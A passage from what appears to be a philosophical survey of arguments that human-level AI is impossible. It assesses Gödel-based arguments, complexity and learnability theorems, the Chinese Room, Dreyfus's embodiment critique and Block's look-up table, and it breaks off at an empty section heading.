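In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to overcome these difficulties. He first argued that mathematicians do not find truths with an algorithm they could know to be sound, meaning one that proves only truths. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, agrees but thinks this is no threat to AI, because people might be using a sound algorithm without being able to tell it is sound.

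Penrose thought it unlikely that mathematicians use a sound algorithm whose soundness they cannot recognize. If they did, he argued, they could check its axioms and rules one by one and would accept each of them, since they would hardly rely on rules they considered dubious. Chalmers objects that the algorithm need not resemble a list of axioms. It might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes in a statement and answers yes or no. Logicians could translate the simulation into axioms and rules, but the rules might be about as complicated as the brain, and nobody could tell by inspecting them that they never led to a mistake.

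In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) accepted that a sound but unrecognisable algorithm is logically possible, but called it far-fetched. It would have to handle mathematics well beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and he could not see how natural selection would have produced it when such mathematics was of no use to our remote ancestors. He suggested that evolution had instead favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand. This is a weak argument against computation. Even if a general ability evolved for everyday purposes and later turned out to be good for set theory, someone would still have to show that a computer could not have it.

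Penrose also had a newer argument, which does not require anyone to inspect the algorithm. A mathematician supposes "I am *F*", meaning that *F* captures every method of proof that people could in principle use. The mathematician's methods are sound, so *F* must be sound. If we add the statement "I am *F*" to *F*, the larger system must also be sound, so its Gödel sentence is true but the system cannot prove it. But the mathematician has just deduced that this sentence is true using only *F*'s methods and the supposition. The larger system has both, so it should be able to prove the sentence too. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that the mathematician is not *F*, whatever system *F* may be.

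Chalmers found no obvious flaw in this argument, but came to suspect its premise that people know they are sound. He showed that the premise leads to a contradiction even without any reference to computers. Take a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "I do not believe *S*". A reasoner who believes *S* will also believe that they do not believe it. They can notice that they do believe it, so they have contradicted themselves. The reasoner can work this out in advance, so they know that if they are consistent, they do not believe *S*. If they are also completely certain that they are consistent, they will conclude that they do not believe *S*. That conclusion is equivalent to *S*, so they now believe *S* and have contradicted themselves. Chalmers concludes that people may be sound, but cannot know it with complete certainty.

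Penrose replied that this contradiction arises only if the reasoner may judge every kind of sentence. He had limited his argument to claims that a particular computation never halts, and *S* is not one of these. He described an imaginary reasoner that asserts all the true claims of this kind and no false ones, and said that it could trust itself without contradiction. This avoids Chalmers's example, but it leaves open whether Penrose's whole argument can be stated within the same limits, since "I am *F*" and "*F* is sound" are more complicated than a claim about one computation.

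Later attempts to make Penrose's argument precise have counted against it. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) constructs a theory in which sentences about truth and proof can apply to themselves, as the argument requires. The argument is invalid in that theory, which can neither prove nor refute that the mind surpasses every machine. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* reports that no consistent theory can express the argument in a straightforward way. It describes a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature that the paper describes as pathological.

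### Where the line would fall

Even if one of these arguments worked, it would draw the line between people and machines in an odd place. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many ways, perhaps in nearly all, and admitted that the question they fail on is "rather niggling, even trivial". A trivial difference was enough for his purpose, which was to refute the view that minds are machines. Penrose concluded that the brain must depend on physics that no computer can simulate, and he proposed quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. His conclusion would rule out human-level intelligence in computers, but not in a device that used the same physics. Feferman found it extremely implausible that the mind is computational, but wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that conviction.

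The line would pass the first two tests for a principled line, because it names a fixed property and has a theorem to explain why machines lack it. But it would exclude ordinary people, most of whom have never heard of a Gödel sentence and could not recognise one. Lucas himself calls the reasoning "very fiddling". Penrose says he is concerned with what mathematicians could perceive in principle, once they have corrected all their errors. He grants that it might seem reasonable to think that real mathematicians are computational even if the ideal they strive for is not, though he doubts that this could explain how they get close to the ideal. His concession matters more here than his doubt, because a human-level AI only has to match real people.

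It is also unclear what failure anyone would observe. Lucas accepts that a machine could simulate any particular piece of human behaviour, and denies only that one machine could simulate every possible piece. Everything people have ever said or written is finite, so for any examination a person could sit, his argument allows a machine that gives the same answers. An examiner also could not test a large AI system by showing it its own Gödel sentence, because the sentence would have to encode the system's entire program, and no human examiner could see whether it was true.

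The theorem has no bearing on whether a machine can hold a conversation, plan a journey or design an experiment. Koellner limits his question to mathematical output, and sets aside creativity, moral judgement and falling in love. Seeing whether a machine can prove new theorems or follow a recipe would not test Lucas's argument. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of theorems that limit AI, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) assume that intelligent behaviour is computable. They take results like Gödel's to show that nobody can have a complete guarantee that a system is secure, which limits human engineers as much as machines.

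Lucas allowed that engineers might create a mind. Turing had suggested that a sufficiently complex machine might start to have ideas of its own, much as a pile of uranium behaves differently above a critical size. Lucas found this implausible but thought it might be true. But if such a system could answer the Gödel question, he would say that it was no longer a machine and that its makers had found a new way to produce minds. So his conclusion that no machine can match the mind is compatible with engineers building something out of "valves and relays" that matches people at everything.

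## Whether human intelligence can be modelled or learned from data

Someone can accept that the brain is a physical system, and even that thinking is a kind of computation, and still doubt that engineers will ever find the right program. To find it, they would have to write down a model of how people think or train a machine on examples of what people do. Landgrebe and Smith argue that neither will work, because human intelligence is not the kind of thing mathematics can model. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning such a program from examples would take an astronomical amount of time, even if one exists. Both arguments concern ordinary abilities such as conversation and perception, which a human-level AI would certainly need, whereas Gödel-based arguments concern what a mathematician can prove.

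### Conversation as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, gave an early version of their argument, which is about conversation:

1. There can be no mathematical model of how people behave in a dialogue.
2. Computer programs implement mathematical models, so no program can reproduce this behaviour.
3. A machine with general intelligence would have to be able to hold a human dialogue.
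4. So there can be no AGI.

They defend the third step by pointing out that nearly all useful work involves language. Even a robot that only carries goods has to understand a warning, and a machine that processes insurance claims has to understand what claimants wrote.

The first step is the controversial one, and they give three reasons for it. Dialogue does not fit any known type of model, partly because what people say next depends on much more than the last remark. Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine. Speakers also leave much of their meaning unsaid, so a machine could not learn it from their words alone.

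Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) extends this argument to human intelligence as a whole. They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour follows explicit equations, from complex systems. In a complex system, the parts affect one another, energy keeps flowing through the system, behaviour depends on context, and the range of possible states changes over time. Their examples include the climate, the brain and a turbulent fluid. They think science can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, and that faster computers would not help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has obtained.

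### A gamble with two averages

*Why machines will still not rule the world* states the argument in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history is the same as the average over many separate cases. For example, one person who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll it once each.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. The average of the two multipliers is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who gets one head and one tail ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. In a long game heads and tails come up about equally often, so a typical player's wealth is multiplied by about √0.9 ≈ 0.949 each round,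 a loss of about 5%.

Two rounds show how both can be true. The four equally likely results are 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.36 times the stake. Their average is 1.1025, a gain of about 10%, although three players out of four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few players with enormous winnings pull the average up to 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the stake, while the median is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 of it. A player needs at least 56 heads to come out ahead, which happens about 14% of the time.

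So a figure that is correct for a crowd can badly mislead any one member of it. Landgrebe and Smith think that data about human behaviour can mislead a machine in a similar way, but they warn that the gamble is much simpler than a real complex system. Although the gamble is non-ergodic, anyone who knows the two multipliers can calculate the chance of every outcome. The coin also behaves the same way in every round, so a machine trained on the first fifty tosses could predict the odds for the next fifty as well as anybody. Non-ergodicity alone does not prevent people from modelling a process or machines from learning about it. Their argument also depends on the claim that the odds in human affairs keep changing.

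### Learning from a past that differs from the future

Engineers train a machine by adjusting it to make fewer errors on a set of examples. If the machine *f* receives the input *x*ᵢ and the right answer is *y*ᵢ, a *loss* ℓ measures how far off its answer is. The average loss over *n* examples is

(1/*n*) × [ℓ(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + ℓ(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)].

Engineers use this figure to estimate how large the machine's errors will be on new inputs. Statistical theory supports the estimate if the new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each kind of input turns up as often as before. A spam filter trained on last year's email should work on this year's if spammers have not changed their habits. If they have, a low error on last year's email does not guarantee a low error on this year's.

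Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, so a machine will always encounter situations that its training data did not cover. In their view, no sample of past behaviour, however large, would be adequate.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a machine has no guarantee of performing well when conditions change, and engineers have good reason to worry about this. But a machine may still perform well without a guarantee, and people don't have one either. A doctor who sees the first patients in an epidemic has to rely on experience of other diseases, which sometimes works and sometimes doesn't. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". If brains can do this, then at least some physical systems can cope with a changing world, and Landgrebe and Smith need another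 reason why computers can't.

Their reason is that a computer needs a mathematical model and a brain does not. But a machine does not always need a model of everything that affects it. A thermostat keeps a room warm through unpredictable weather without a model of the weather. It compares the temperature with a setting and turns the heating on or off. Conversation is vastly harder, but the example shows that coping with a complex system is different from predicting it. People in a conversation don't need to know in advance how it will go.

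### Large networks and computable physics

Under the universal approximation theorem, a network with one hidden layer of artificial neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region to any desired accuracy, if the layer is large enough. Supporters of neural networks sometimes use this theorem to argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network must approximate it closely.

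*Why machines will still not rule the world* replies that the theorem guarantees only that a suitable network exists, not that engineers can find it by training on a finite amount of data. The theorem also concerns a fixed function on a fixed range of inputs, but the situations people face keep changing, and there may be no stable function to approximate.

The point about training is correct, and it defeats the appeal to the theorem. The claim that behaviour has no stable function behind it is less certain. People respond differently to the same remark on different days, but this may be because of what happened in between, which can be part of the input. A language model, for instance, takes in the conversation so far and not just the last word. The difficulty would then be missing data rather than mathematics, because nobody records everything that has shaped a person.

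The other reply that Landgrebe and Smith discuss comes from physics. David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, which would include the brain. Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, so they accept that the brain is entirely physical. They object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and, more importantly, that nobody can measure the starting state needed to simulate a brain from the laws of physics. That state would include roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings that the brain exchanges energy and information with.

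This makes an atom-by-atom copy look hopeless. It is a weaker objection to Chalmers's argument from brain emulation, which requires only enough detail to produce roughly the same behaviour. Engineers may not need to know where each atom is, just as a balloonist does not need to follow each molecule of gas. Nobody knows how much detail they would need, and it could be far more than anyone can measure in a living brain.

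Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would not help, because it would follow a single history and could not forecast an open environment. This goes too far, since a person also lives through a single history and forecasts badly. An exact simulation of an ordinary person would converse as well as that person, which is all that human-level AI requires.

### How good the model has to be

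William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith's book mixes two claims. The first is that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems, and the second is that no such method can exist. Only the second would make AGI impossible, but he thinks the book's evidence supports only the first. For example, Landgrebe and Smith write that complex systems do not meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model".

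Landgrebe and Smith consider whether new mathematics might help, but answer that it would have to be a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, had ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority. He points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The comparison would work if they had something like the law of conservation of energy, which any perpetual motion machine would violate. They also offer no mathematical proof of impossibility like the one for the halting problem. A specialist textbook they rely on even describes complex systems as "algorithmic".

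Landgrebe and Smith's case might still be good without being a proof. Mathematicians have long worked on turbulence and still cannot model it exactly, and it is reasonable to expect the brain to be harder. But this matters only if human-level AI needs an exact model, and Rapaport's other objection is that it doesn't. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars would need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers have accidents, though, and a car that had fewer serious ones would drive at least as well as they do. Landgrebe and Smith also expect a machine to miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but people do both too.

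Rapaport goes further and argues that every useful model leaves things out. He takes this from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who held that anyone trying to take account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act. Animals' senses ignore most of what goes on around them, and people deal with the world through incomplete ideas of it. If people can manage with partial models, machines could too.

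He also distinguishes matching what a system does from copying how it does it. Two programs can alphabetise the same list of names by completely different methods. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Many AI researchers, however, aim to match the brain's abilities by whatever means work. Building such a machine would not require understanding the brain, much as engineers built aeroplanes without fully understanding feathers.

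Landgrebe and Smith respond to proposals for approximate models by saying that an approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Small errors grow until the model and the real system behave quite differently. This is a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will say days later, but much less of a problem for building a machine that talks like a person. Two people given the same opening remark would soon be having different conversations, and both would still be talking like humans. Rapaport makes this point by saying that human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to get within that range.

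None of this shows that anyone will succeed. Rapaport thought in 2023 that language models lacked real memory, reasoning and planning, and that engineers would have to combine them with other techniques. He thought Landgrebe and Smith had shown at most that statistical learning alone is not enough. That is a version of the method claim, which is much weaker than the impossibility claim they set out to defend.

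### Benchmarks as evidence

In 2022, Landgrebe and Smith thought it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately to a conversation as a whole. The chatbot ChatGPT came out that November. Rapaport thinks ChatGPT arguably does generate such responses, although he agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that it does not understand the responses it generates.

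In their later paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that high test scores overstate what such systems can do. One of their examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model often failed and finding serious faults in 59.4% of them. It had also found that models could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory. Leading models scored only about 23% on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, when it was released. Landgrebe and Smith admit that this is partly because its tasks are longer and harder.

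These faults distort scores in opposite directions. Remembering a solution raises a model's score above what it deserves, but some of the faulty tests lowered scores by rejecting correct solutions. So the audit shows that the benchmark was unreliable, but not how good the models were.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith write that flawed benchmarks do not vindicate their thesis that no machine will ever have general intelligence. A flawed benchmark shows only that one test failed to measure one ability. They also accept that models continue to improve on tests that guard against memorised answers, though more slowly.

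They do predict that if examiners keep renewing a test with material no system has seen, machines will fail because they cannot cope with sequences of words or symbols "absent from their training material". This is false if taken literally, because nearly every long sentence people type into a chatbot is new, and chatbots usually give a relevant answer. The prediction is presumably about situations that are new in some deeper way. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against that version too, unless closed puzzles are too simple to matter. The prediction would be a better test of their thesis if they said beforehand how new a situation has to be, and how badly machines must do in it compared with people.

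### Learning human behaviour under ideal conditions

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence cannot be modelled because the world is too disorderly. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the task would be hopeless even without the disorder. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia can collect as many examples of human behaviour as time allows, all free of errors and irrelevant details, and can use any existing or future learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thought is computation, so that a program for it exists. If Ingenia cannot succeed under these conditions, real engineers, who train their systems on messy text from the internet, should have even less hope.

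The argument depends on whether a problem is tractable, which means that some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. An exhaustive search, like that of the early proof-finding programs, can take 2ⁿ steps, which is too many: if *n* is 100, *n*² is 10,000, but 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Ingenia's problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem. Nearly all computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it, so the conclusion depends on that belief.

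They call Ingenia's problem *AI-by-Learning*. Ingenia samples pairs, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person did in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and *n* is the length of the string that describes the situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that people might show in situation *s*. Ingenia has to find a program *A*, small enough to fit in the available memory *K*, such that

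probability that *A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*).

The fraction on the right is the score a program would get by choosing behaviours at random, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which *A* must beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*.

Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show any of 10 of them. A random choice is human-like 1% of the time. If the situations are 100 digits long and the margin is 1/*n*², the program only has to be human-like 1.01% of the time. Ingenia's method only has to find such a program with a probability that isn't negligible by the same standard.

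### The proof

The proof uses another problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. A computer is given a size limit *k* and can draw samples, each a string of *n* binary digits with a label of 0 or 1. It has to decide whether some efficient program no larger than *k* predicts every label correctly, or whether no program of that size predicts the labels noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

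It is hard to tell whether labels follow a perfect rule or are random, even though the two possibilities are very different, because a perfect rule can exist and be very hard to find. Labels produced with a secret code, for example, would look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. So a computer's failure to find a pattern doesn't prove that there is none. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

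Van Rooij and colleagues then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also provide a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Suppose that a learning method *M* solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set the memory limit *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run *M* on samples from this case, and test the program it produces on new samples.
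4. Do this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If that program does noticeably better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, each run of *M* has some chance of producing a program that beats a coin toss. Even if that chance were only one in a hundred, the probability that all 500 runs fail would be less than 1%. If no program can beat a coin toss, any program from *M* that appears to do so is just lucky, and more testing would expose this. The answer is therefore almost always right. Every step is fast, so *M* would provide a fast solution to an intractable problem. The paper concludes that no such *M* exists and calls this result the Ingenia theorem.

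They conclude from the theorem that any AI system engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", with a superficial likeness to human thought. They say the same of systems meant to reproduce a single capacity, such as language or perception, because each capacity has to deal with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not build the capacities separately and then join them, because doing both quickly would provide a fast method for the whole, which the theorem rules out.

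### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

The reasoning from one problem to the other is valid only if *M* works on the data in step 2. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that *M* need not work on this data. Ingenia wants a method that learns from human behaviour, but the strings and labels in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow any pattern that a computer can generate quickly, whether or not it resembles anything people do. A method could therefore fail completely on these strings and still learn human behaviour very well.

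The full proof avoids this gap by requiring *M* to work for any distribution of the data. The proof is then valid, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce, and engineers who hope to build AGI do not need such a method. As Guerzhoy notes, computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some of these patterns cannot be learned efficiently.

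If the proof showed that human behaviour is unlearnable, it would show the same about many things that machines have already learned. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and neural networks learned to classify them well in 2012. Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet pictures" throughout the proof without changing the mathematics, because the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. The proof would then imply that learning to classify these pictures is intractable. It would also imply this about learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above the midpoint of the scale, which is easy.

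This objection defeats the proof as it stands. An intractable problem can have many easy cases. For example, finding values for a set of variables that make a list of logical conditions all true is NP-hard in general, but easy if no condition mentions more than two variables. Showing that human behaviour is hard to learn therefore requires a claim about human behaviour in particular, just as showing that a particular list is hard requires examining that list. For the same reason, Ingenia's ideal conditions do not make the result a lower limit on the difficulty that real engineers face. Van Rooij and colleagues made the problem easier by giving Ingenia perfect data, but harder by allowing the data to follow any pattern.

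They could answer that human behaviour is close to arbitrary. They stress that people can apply any belief to any new problem, and that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, a record of what people do would include the results of computations that are as hard to reverse as a good secret code is to break, and no method could learn those computations from their results alone.

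Guerzhoy sees several difficulties with a repair like this. People have little working memory, so they do long calculations on paper. A machine can learn from these intermediate steps if the data include them, and the task becomes unnatural if they are left out. A machine couldn't learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but neither could other people, so this would not be a failure to reach human level. Finally, people mostly follow procedures that somebody has already described, often in a computer program that could be part of the training data.

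A successful repair would also have to deal with *inductive bias*, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a structure suited to pictures, so they needed much less searching to find a good solution. No method is best for every possible pattern, but a method can be very good for the patterns that actually occur. Children seem to be an example, since they learn to talk and behave like the people around them in a few years, from data much worse than Ingenia's. If the theorem applied to every way of learning human behaviour from examples, it would imply that children can't learn it either. A defender of the theorem might reply that evolution has given children brains already suited to the task. This is plausible, but it means that a learner with the right starting point can succeed. Whether engineers can find such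 a starting point for a machine is an open question. Guerzhoy allows that they may never find one, and says only that nobody has proved it impossible.

Van Rooij and colleagues also argue from experience that AI systems often seem human-like in casual tests but turn out not to be when researchers test them more rigorously. There is evidence for this, and it deserves to be taken seriously even if one rejects the theorem. But they then claim that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. If every success is a sign of a bad test, no result could count against their view, and their line between narrow and human-level AI would fail the requirement that it predict an observable failure.

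They also say that existing systems fall short even of the theorem's low standard. This is hard to believe. A language model continues sentences as a person might far more often than a program that picks words at random, and the standard requires only a slight improvement on chance. They could reply that the standard applies to all human situations and that what matters is how performance changes as situations become more complex. That is a fair reading of the mathematics, since intractability concerns what happens as *n* grows. But it also means the theorem does not imply failure at any particular level of complexity, including the level people deal with.

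*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later article for psychologists, warns against confusing AI systems with theories of the mind or with minds themselves. It repeats the argument in terms of time, saying that no existing system can realistically have a person's general abilities because engineers built each one in hours, months or years rather than eons. This would follow if learning human behaviour took eons, but the theorem shows only that learning arbitrary patterns would take that long.

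## Understanding and the body as the dividing line

Some philosophers would say that a program could talk just as people do and still understand nothing, because they think understanding takes more than the right program. Others expect that any machine without a body and a life among people will sooner or later get ordinary things wrong. Both groups see a difference in kind between such machines and people, but only the second predicts that the machines will fail at something.

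### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument about understanding comes from the philosopher John Searle. His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Readers infer that he did not eat it. Schank's programs could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants, and some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story. Searle called this view "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats programs only as tools for studying the mind.

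John Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a pile of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to decide which symbols to pass back. He does not know that the people outside call these symbols stories, questions and answers. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

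Searle has now done everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but no semantics (the symbols mean nothing to the computer).

A common answer, the systems reply, is that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. He added that if processing inputs into outputs is enough for a system to understand, his stomach might understand things too.

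John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, answered Searle in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He agreed that a man who had memorised the rules would not understand Chinese, but thought that the process the man was carrying out might. He compared the two to Mr Hyde and Dr Jekyll, who share a body. The reply is reasonable because a process can have abilities that the person carrying it out lacks. Someone who has never heard of chess could follow a chess program's instructions with pencil and paper and produce strong moves without knowing that they were playing a game. So the man's ignorance of Chinese does not prove that nothing in the room understands it. But McCarthy's reply does not prove that something does, because the only evidence is the quality of the answers, and Searle denies that good answers are enough.

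Supporters of the robot reply would put the computer inside a robot with a camera and working arms, so that its symbols are connected to real hamburgers. Searle said they were thereby conceding that handling symbols is not enough by itself. He also thought he could do the robot's computing without gaining any understanding. Some of the symbols he received would come from the camera, and some he passed out would move the arms, but he wouldn't know this and would still be matching symbols by their shapes.

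Searle gave a similar answer to the suggestion that the program might simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He argued that a man could get the same result by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, such a simulation copies the brain's pattern of activity but not its power to produce understanding. This objection does not undermine Chalmers's argument that brain emulation would give human-level AI, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

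### Performance without understanding

Searle never claimed that the room would give worse answers than a person. He also considered a robot with a simulated brain and behaviour indistinguishable from a human's. He agreed that people would find it irresistible to believe that the robot had a mind, until they learned that a program explained everything it did.

Searle's line therefore meets three of the four conditions for a principled line. It names a fixed property, gives a reason programs lack it and puts ordinary people on the human-level side. But it predicts no observable failure. Someone could accept everything Searle wrote and still expect a machine to match people at every cognitive task within a year.

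Searle did not make the impossibility claim either. He thought that machines can obviously think, since people are machines. He also thought an artificial device could understand Chinese if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and he left it to science to find out which materials have those powers. But he denied that running a certain program is enough for a device to understand.

Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm does not leave anyone wet, to explain why a simulation might lack what it simulates. The comparison does not hold for everything, since a simulated calculator gives real answers to sums. Searle accepts that his desk adding machine can calculate without understanding anything. Designing an experiment or diagnosing an illness is more like addition than rain, because a correct diagnosis is equally useful whether or not the system that produced it understood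 medicine.

A sceptic could also predict that systems without understanding will be unreliable, but that prediction needs its own evidence. The Chinese Room thought experiment cannot provide that evidence, because it assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's.

### Dreyfus on skill and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus did predict failure. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that people cope with the world mainly through skill rather than by consulting facts and rules, an idea he took from Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. A learner may change gear at the speed the instructor recommends, while an experienced driver does it by feel and thinks about something else. Dreyfus held that the experienced driver is not following the same rules faster, and may not be following any rules.

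Much of Dreyfus's case was against symbolic AI, the leading approach at the time, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules for a machine to apply. One difficulty is that rules need interpreting. The safe distance between two cars depends on the road, the weather and the other driver, and a rule for taking these into account would itself need interpreting. Another is that there is no obvious limit to the common-sense facts a program would need. A program with a script about restaurants cannot determine whether the customer ate with his mouth or his ear unless its programmers have supplied that fact or others that imply it. Adding more facts also makes it harder for the program to find the few that matter, whereas people usually notice what matters without searching. Dreyfus also accused the field of the first-step fallacy, treating success on a limited task as a first step on a continuous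 path to general intelligence.

These objections have much less force against neural networks, because engineers train them on examples instead of writing down rules. Dreyfus recognised this, and in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart raised a different objection. Any set of examples fits many patterns, and a network may learn one that no person would. They thought that to generalise as people do, a network might need a body like ours and human needs, desires and emotions. People group a kitchen chair, a beanbag and a tree stump together because they can sit on all three, and they sit because they have legs that bend and get tired. This objection applies to any system without a body, however engineers build it.

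Dreyfus's line satisfies all four conditions. Embodied skill is a fixed property, there is a reason a rack of servers lacks it, ordinary people have it, and a machine without it should make mistakes that people do not. A machine with a suitable body could cross the line, so the line supports the method claim rather than the impossibility claim.

The view that a system needs its own body to talk sensibly about everyday things makes predictions, so it can turn out to be wrong. Language models have no bodies, yet they can say which objects in a forest would do as a seat, which counts against this view. People have evidently written down much of what they learned through their bodies, and a network can learn it from the text. This does not show that people have written down everything a machine would need.

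Philosophers discussed possible gaps of this kind in Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* in early 2026. One cited the statistician Gary Smith, who had asked language models to draw a possum with some body parts labelled. The models drew good possums but put most of the labels in the wrong places, with "ear" pointing to a foot. The suggested explanation was that children learn where ears are by experience and hardly anyone writes it down. Another participant replied that developers had probably trained the image-handling parts of the system separately from the language model, and expected them to fix the problem in one to three years. If training on more pictures fixes it, the mistake was not due to the lack of a body.

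A stronger example from the same discussion is law professors' finding that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Written judgments leave out some of what sways judges, so a model can't learn it from them. This resembles the unwritten know-how that Dreyfus had in mind. But law students have bodies too, and they still don't decide cases like judges. They lack experience of the job, and a machine might be able to acquire some of that without a body.

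### The look-up table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no behaviour, however good, guarantees intelligence. He was arguing against the view that being intelligent just means being able to respond sensibly to anything anyone says. Block imagines programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and types the next sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on.

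This machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are (10⁴)⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible exchanges of 500 words, so the table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰). Most of these exchanges would be gibberish, but the table would still be too large without them. Block discusses an estimate that assumes 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences. Storing only one reply to each remark would also save space, but if the judge types half of the 500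 words, the table still needs 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2014) worked out how long a test such a machine could pass. He estimated that speech carries about 17 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Even if the machine could store one bit in every Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atomic nucleus, a store billions of light years across would cover only about 37 seconds of conversation. Making it ten times as wide would add only 0.6 seconds.

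A machine that size would also take billions of years to find an answer. If it has to be small enough to reply during the test, the limit falls to about 27 seconds. With a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile could manage less than six seconds.

### Compact programs and generalisation

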